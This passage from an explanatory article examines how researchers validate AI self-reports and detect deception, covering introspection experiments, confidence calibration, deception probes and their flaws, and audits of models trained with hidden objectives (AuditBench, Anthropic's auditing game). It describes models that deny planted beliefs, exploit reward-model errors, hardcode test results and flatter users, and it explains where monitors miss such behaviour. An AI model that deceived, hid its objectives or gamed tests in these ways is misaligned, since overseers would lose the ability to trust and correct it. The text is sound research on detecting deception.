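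The ratings also failed to separate the states. Only 9 of the 32 were more closely related to the probe for their own state than to any of the other three. In one Llama model, the happiness rating had an association of 0.77 with the probe for interest and only 0.10 with the probe for happiness. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the ratings lack discriminant validity. They changed little when the models were asked how the user seemed to feel rather than how they themselves felt. If a driver always gave her passenger the same sleepiness rating as herself, an experimenter would suspect that the ratings reflected the road conditions rather than how sleepy either of them was.

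The fault could lie partly in the probes. Martorell and Bianchi built them from replies that the models wrote under instructions to be happy or sad, so the probes may detect a cheerful style of writing. The researchers checked that pushing activations along a probe's direction changed the tone of the replies as intended, but that check can't distinguish tone from a state behind it. Even if the probes are poor, a rating that mixes up four states and depends so strongly on when the model is asked can't serve as the reference for any of them.

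### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

A driver's rating of her own fatigue carries special weight because she can feel something her passenger can't. Researchers call this privileged access, and they can test whether a model has it by comparing the model's statements about itself with an outsider's predictions about it.

The results so far differ by subject. In an experiment that Lederman and Mahowald describe, Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour did. But Song and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage when they asked some smaller models about their knowledge of language. Researchers can test for such an advantage by asking a model which of two sentences is better and comparing its answer with the probabilities it assigns to them. If the model has privileged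 access, its answers should fit its own probabilities better than they fit another model's.

The two findings are compatible. Singh and colleagues note that Binder and colleagues had trained their models for the task, and that such a model could succeed by simulating itself and reporting the result, much as a driver might imagine a fox in the road when asked whether she would brake for one. Nobody else can run exactly that simulation, so the model's access is privileged, but it does not require the model to observe an internal state. Different models probably have much the same knowledge of grammar, so privileged access would add little there.

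Other apparent successes don't require access to internal states. In one experiment that Singh and colleagues re-examined, a model knew that the capital of France is Paris but was given a prompt saying it is Rome. The original researchers used the model's activations to work out how strong each belief was and sorted the results into three classes. They then gave the model examples and asked it to predict the class of new cases. Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time for one of the two beliefs. A simple classifier was right 50% of the time using only words such as "France" and "Rome", with no information about the model's processing. The model may have used its internal state, but this result is not evidence that it did.

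### Whether the description arises from the process described

An accurate report may also have a different cause from the behaviour it describes. A model could learn to choose quiet washing machines and separately learn to say that it likes quiet ones. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a way to distinguish such reports from grounded ones.

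Researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to choose products on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character had randomly chosen preferences, such as how much noise matters compared with price. The training data showed these preferences only through examples of the character's choices. In a separate conversation, the researchers then asked the model how much weight the character gives to each feature, which they had never trained it to report. Because the preferences were random, the model could not have worked out the correct answers from common sense.

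| | Earlier in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of choices with the intended preferences | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation of reports with the model's own choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices. Smaller versions eventually chose equally well but never learned to describe their choices accurately. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model can describe its behaviour accurately.

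Atkinson and colleagues then used the earlier and later versions to make 32 pairs of models, training each pair on one new character. Both models in a pair made good choices, but only the one built on the later version described them accurately. For each model, they calculated how much each trained component contributed to the choices and how much to the reports, then compared the two patterns. A similarity of 1 would mean that the same components contributed in the same proportions. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.16 to 0.36.

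This is some of the best evidence so far that a description can draw on the process it describes, and the method doesn't require anyone to understand the description. However, all the accurate reporters were built on the later version and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so the similarity might reflect some other difference between the versions. A harder test would include accurate and inaccurate reporters built on the same version. The preferences also belonged to fictional characters, and nobody knows whether a model's account of its own tendencies would have the same internal pattern.

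### Stated confidence

Self-reports of confidence are the easiest to check, because the model's answers can be marked right or wrong. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, for example if 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

Calibration alone shows little about where a model's confidence ratings come from. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. If it gives 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell which answers are more likely to be right. A more useful model might give 90% for 500 geography questions, of which it gets 450 right, and 50% for 500 chess questions, of which it gets 250 right. But anyone who knew that the model is better at geography could have assigned the same ratings without looking inside it. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about people, whose sense of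 how well they will remember something can come from how familiar it is instead of from the memory itself.

To test whether a model's confidence depends only on the question, researchers could ask the same question many times. If the model is more confident when it answers correctly, the question alone can't explain the difference, though the wording of the answer still might. Researchers would also need to give the question and answer to another model and see whether it predicts which answers are correct equally well. If it does, the first model's confidence may be an ordinary judgement about the text.

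"Confidence" can also mean either the chance that an answer is correct or the probability that the model's network assigned to the answer when producing it. The second is an internal state that researchers can read exactly. Suppose a network assigns 95% probability to the wrong answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If the model reports 95%, it describes its internal state accurately but misleads its user. If it has learned that its answers about capitals are often wrong and reports 60%, that figure is a better guide to whether the answer is correct but a less accurate description of the internal state.

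In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) observes that training models to state their confidence, including in work from 2025 and 2026, usually involves checking the stated numbers against whether the answers were correct, which anyone can see from outside the model. A well-calibrated model may therefore have learned which questions are hard rather than how to read its own state.

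### States for which a self-report could serve as a reference

Geiping proposes to train models to answer questions about their internal states that have exact answers. He compares this with proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. A person can close her eyes, say where her arm is and then look. Some models route each piece of text through a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and one of his questions is which expert ranked highest for a particular word at a particular layer. With 256 experts, a guess would almost always be wrong, and nothing in the text reveals the answer, but researchers can look it up. Other questions are about the probabilities the network assigned to possible next words.

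He reports that models can learn to answer such questions without losing other abilities. The researchers have to keep collecting new answers during training, because training changes the network and old answers would describe an earlier version of it. A model trained on outdated answers could only learn to predict the state from the text.

Self-reports could become a dependable measure of states like these, with known error rates. Researchers can read these states directly, so they still wouldn't need the reports as a reference. The reports would mainly be useful as grounds for trusting other reports, about states that nobody can read. Geiping traces this idea to a proposal by Perez and Long, who hoped that training a model on checkable questions about itself would also make its other self-reports more accurate. Pain scales for patients who can't speak rest on the same kind of assumption.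 The assumption is harder to justify for models, because the ability to report which expert handled a word may have nothing in common with the ability to report a goal.

Before researchers use a model's report as the reference for an intention, they should at least check that it works in cases where the intention is known. The report should change when the intention changes, but not when only the wording of the question changes. It should be more accurate than an outsider's prediction from the same text, and its error rate should be low and known in cases where researchers have not altered the model. Reports of preferences that researchers have trained into a model come closest to meeting these conditions, though so far mainly in larger models and for fictional characters.

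A model's reports of happiness and similar states are harder to validate. A driver's rating is the reference for felt sleepiness because nobody doubts that she feels something and that she is the one who feels it. For a model, both are open questions, and there are no known cases on which to test its answers. Its rating can be at most one imperfect measure among several. Researchers who combine it with a probe should take the probe's reading before they ask the question, or the same disturbance will affect both.

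## Checking outputs against a model's internals and against planted states

Researchers can read a probe without asking the model anything, so they avoid the disturbance a question causes. Some hope to detect lies this way even when a model's answers and visible reasoning look honest. But a probe has to learn from examples that someone has judged to be lies. Researchers can also build a state into a model on purpose, so that they know the right answer in advance.

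### How researchers build a probe

A probe looks for a pattern in a model's activations. To build one for deception, researchers take these steps:

1. Collect replies and label each one honest or deceptive.
2. Record the model's activations at one layer for each reply.
3. Find the direction that separates the two groups. The simplest way is to subtract the average for the honest replies from the average for the deceptive ones.
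4. Score a new reply by multiplying each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and adding up the results.
5. Choose a threshold above which a reply counts as deceptive.

Suppose each reply had only two activations instead of thousands. If the average is (3, 2) for deceptive replies and (1, 3) for honest ones, the direction is the difference between them, (2, −1). A new reply with activations (2, 1) scores 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3. The average deceptive reply scores 4 and the average honest reply −1, so the new reply looks more like the deceptive ones.

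Many probes use logistic regression instead, which chooses the weights that best predict the labels and turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 means that roughly 90% of the training replies with similar scores had the label "deceptive". It doesn't mean a 90% chance that the model is lying, because lies may be much rarer in real use and look different.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published one of the best-known deception probes in 2025. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from AISI, describes the probe's design and repeats the work. The probe's developers gave a model factual statements with instructions to be either honest or deceptive, and trained the probe to tell the resulting activations apart. They scored each reply by averaging the probe's output over the reply's tokens, and meant to set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary replies would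 exceed it.

They reported that the probe caught 96% of the deceptive replies in a set of role-play scenarios. But Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all replies, instead of each reply's average score. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2%. Pooling can hide false alarms in short replies. For example, if two of 100 honest replies consist of one high-scoring token each and the other 98 have 200 tokens each, those two replies contain about 0.01% of the tokens but make up 2% of the replies.

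A 1% false-alarm rate may also be too high for constant monitoring. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, the corrected probe would give about 73 correct alarms and 999 false ones in 100,000 replies.

### Staged lies as labels

In this training data, a statement counted as deceptive because it followed an instruction to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test deception detectors. The paper focuses on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Staged lies may not qualify.

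Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A dog may whine at the door because it has learned that whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, that suggests a habit. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be responding to the name without aiming to mislead her.

Role play is harder to classify, because a model may write false sentences without trying to fool anyone, as a novelist does. In one scenario from a widely used honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it also described its "ramrod straight" posture, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety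 researcher or an engineer.

A prompt may change what the model takes to be true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt changed the model's belief about its identity, the model was answering honestly when it wrongly said it was Qwen.

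Errors in the answer key can also produce wrong labels. In one test, a model counts as lying if it answers a question on a dangerous subject correctly in a harmless setting but incorrectly when the user states a harmful purpose. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the questions, and it flagged about 30% as having a wrong, ambiguous or missing correct answer. It also disagreed with 34% of the labels on replies marked as lies. The checker can make mistakes, but manual spot checks suggested a similar error rate. Some of the "lies" may therefore have been correct answers.

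Researchers could avoid the question of intent by looking only for lies, meaning statements the model believes to be false, but they would still have to know what it believes. They could also take their labels from chains of thought in which a model writes down a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models, but point out that a detector tested only on such cases might miss deception that a model doesn't write down. They claim only that nobody can yet test whether existing probes work on strategic deception, not that the probes fail.

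### Probes that respond to disobedience

A probe can also learn to detect something that merely accompanies lying in its training data. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They first compared the characters' false answers with true answers the same model gave as an ordinary assistant. A probe could do well on this comparison just by recognising the instruction to play a character, so they also ran the comparison with both answers placed after the same instruction.

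In a separate test, the researchers asked simple questions with a rule about format. For example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. They then compared "(13)", which is true but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is false but follows it.

The table shows AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A high value means the probe usually rated true answers as more truthful than false ones.

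| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instruction | True answer breaks the format rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Stories in which a character tells the truth or lies | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
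| The researchers' new training data | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The low scores in the third column may not be failures. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. But a probe for insincerity should arguably flag a model playing a flat-earther who says that the Earth is round, which would put its score below 0.5 here. The results of the format test are harder to excuse, because the model isn't playing a character. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the obedient false answer as more truthful, and the exception ranked answers backwards in another test. Many of them had apparently learned to detect disobedience, much as a fatigue detector may learn to recognise the end of a long drive instead of fatigue.

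The new probe's training data included questions that the model had been told to answer incorrectly, so true answers sometimes broke the rules. Its perfect score on the format test is therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.98 on the characters is better evidence, since it had not trained on them. Other confusions probably remain, though. With a different model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the format test and two similar tests, but only 0.17 on the characters when the instruction was the same.

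### Lies trained into a model

Cooney and colleagues tried to produce lies with better evidence that the model believed otherwise. They trained 13 models to act on a hidden belief or tendency and to deny it when asked. One model believed the user was a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb, and its chain of thought gave the user's gender as the reason. When the user asked directly, it said it had no information about gender.

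The researchers discarded any reply whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected new tasks. Two versions of Qwen trained to assume a gender did so in 60% and 78% of cases. An earlier model from a different group, trained to assume that the user was a woman, assumed a man in 23% of cases.

All the detectors that relied on activations or answer probabilities did much worse on these models. A probe built to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies the researchers had requested, but only 0.52, close to chance, on the trained ones. Its AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to rank lies above honest answers. But its threshold no longer separated them, as happened when a heart-rate model moved from sleep-deprived people to a dull drive. The "Did you lie?" probe did somewhat better,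 with a balanced accuracy of 0.65.

A language model that read the chains of thought reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected examples whose chains of thought revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is circular. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes something else, which is already a form of lie detection. Their test can therefore include only lies that some method can detect.

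### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Researchers planted states in these 13 models so that they would know what a detector should find. Researchers can also ask people to look for a planted state without telling them what it is.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such an exercise. The planted objective concerned reward models, programs that stand in for human judgement by scoring a language model's answers during training. These programs have systematic errors, such as favouring features that don't make an answer better. Anthropic's researchers taught a model about these errors and trained it to exploit some of them without revealing that it was doing so. The model also exploited errors that its training had never rewarded, which suggests a general objective rather than separate habits.

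Four teams then investigated the model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three of them had samples of the model's training data and its weights (the numbers that make up the network). Those three found the objective, and the fourth, which had neither, did not. Their success could have come from access to the model's internals or from the data, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that they relied heavily on the data samples. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to give one team only the weights and another only the data.

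Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a similar model that anyone can study, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Cooney and colleagues asked it 22 yes-or-no questions. It answered yes to having a "hidden objective" but no to having a "secret" one. It also answered yes to having a secret objective to take over the world, which nobody had trained into it. The Llama model it was made from also answered yes to having a hidden objective, so the correct answer was weak evidence.

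### Comparing auditing tools

One model and four teams are too few to show which methods work best. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models flattered every user, some invented citations about AI safety and some favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways, combining two kinds of training data with two methods of training the model not to admit it.

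An AI agent investigated each model by chatting with it, sometimes with an additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had no access to the model's internals. It used another model to write varied openings for the investigated model to continue.

Tools that read or changed activations helped with only one of the four types of model, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made little difference with another type and slightly lowered success with the other two.

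This doesn't mean the activations held less information, because an agent also has to interpret what a tool shows it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features correctly pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

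The scoring also resembles the European drowsiness test, which counts hits but sets no limit on false alarms. Nine wrong guesses do not lower the agent's score. An auditor who suspected every model of flattery would find every model that flatters, but developers could not act on such suspicions.

### From planted states to naturally arising ones

Finding a planted state shows that an auditing method can find states planted in that way. AuditBench directly tests how much the method of planting matters, because the same 14 behaviours appear in all four types of model. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs with the easiest type and 22.2% with the hardest.

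Some tools seem to work partly by recovering traces of the training that planted the behaviour. The tool that had models continue a text did best on models trained on documents that described the planted behaviour, with success rates above 80%. Another tool had the model write the user's messages. One model had been trained to give researchers from Anthropic only praise, and it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, as the users in its training examples had. A model that developed the same bias by accident might not have such examples to repeat.

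Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be unusually easy to audit. Training on one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of a model's activations, while a tendency that emerges during ordinary training may be more spread out. Researchers who use a night without sleep to study drowsiness after a heavy lunch face the same uncertainty, but they can also test people who have just eaten one. AI researchers have no comparable collection of models with confirmed hidden objectives that arose naturally.

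The choice of planted cases affects how reassuring a clean audit is. If audits find 51% of hidden objectives and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance that a model has one from 10% to about 5%. If they find only 22%, a clean result lowers it to 8%. The detection rate for naturally arising objectives might fall outside that range.

It can also be unclear what researchers have planted. Smith and colleagues point out that ordinary training examples change what a model does but don't necessarily change what it believes. A model trained to deny a fact may still believe it, may have stopped believing it, or may have learned only which words to produce. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide something and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. If a detector finds no lie in such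 a model, it may have missed one, or the model may not have been lying.

### Changing a feature to test its effect

A high probe score shows that a pattern in the activations correlates with a label. To find out whether the pattern affects behaviour, researchers can change it and observe the output. Zou and colleagues did this when testing whether models can identify where researchers have altered their activations. They studied attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another.

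The researchers took the outputs of 32 attention heads from an unaltered run and inserted them into an altered one. The model then more often answered that nothing had happened. Changing random groups of 32 heads from the same layers had less effect, so the result did not come merely from changing that many heads. When they redirected the attention of one or two heads in a later layer to a different place in the text, the model most often named that place instead of the right one.

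Zou and colleagues call the first group "gate heads" because changing them changes whether the model reports a place. This name is cautious because it describes only the effect they observed, while a name such as "honesty" would imply much more. One of the AuditBench tools pushed models' activations in a direction calculated from the difference between honest and dishonest responses. The models then often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigating agent's success fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. The direction clearly affected what the models admitted, but "willingness to confess" might be a better name for it than "honesty", since an honest model would not confess to imaginary faults unless it was mistaken about itself.

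To choose between names for a signal, researchers need cases where the names lead to different predictions, such as true answers that break a format rule. If weakening a brain signal in a tired driver improved her steering, researchers would know that the signal affects steering. They would still have to test her when she was bored but well rested to learn whether it reflects sleepiness.

Intervention can also test an explanation of how a model works. Atkinson and colleagues suspected that a model can describe its preferences only if training stores them early enough in the network. A 40-layer Qwen model had failed to describe its preferences when they trained all the layers, but its descriptions became markedly more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. This supports their explanation and doesn't rely on comparing earlier and later versions of the same model.

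Some behaviours may not depend on a single feature that researchers could change. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may find each attack separately by searching through possible continuations, without any component that represents discovered attacks in general. If deception works like this in some models, a probe trained on one set of lies would have no common pattern to detect in another set.

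### Errors that each kind of check can reveal

| Check | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs alone | False claims about behaviour, and conflicts between what a model says and does | Different internal states that produce the same outputs |
| Outputs with internals | Reports that don't depend on the state they describe, and features that don't affect behaviour | Mistakes in the labels, and features with the wrong name |
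| Planted states | Methods that overlook a state known to be present, or report one in models trained without it | Failure on states that leave different traces |

Suppose a model denies that it favours its developer's products, and a probe for lying flags the denial. Evaluators could first swap the product names in their questions. If the model's recommendations change with the names, the denial is false, whatever the probe indicates. They could then apply the probe to true statements about the same products, to check that it isn't just responding to the subject. They could also train some copies of the model to favour the products and others to be neutral, train both groups to deny any bias, and count how often the probe flags each group's denials.

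If the probe flagged 80% of the false denials and 5% of the true ones, it would be useful at least for models trained in this way. The evaluators still wouldn't know whether the original model was lying, because a model can pick up a bias in training without representing it as a bias. If that had happened, its denial would be a mistake, not a lie, and a probe that detected only lies would correctly not flag it.
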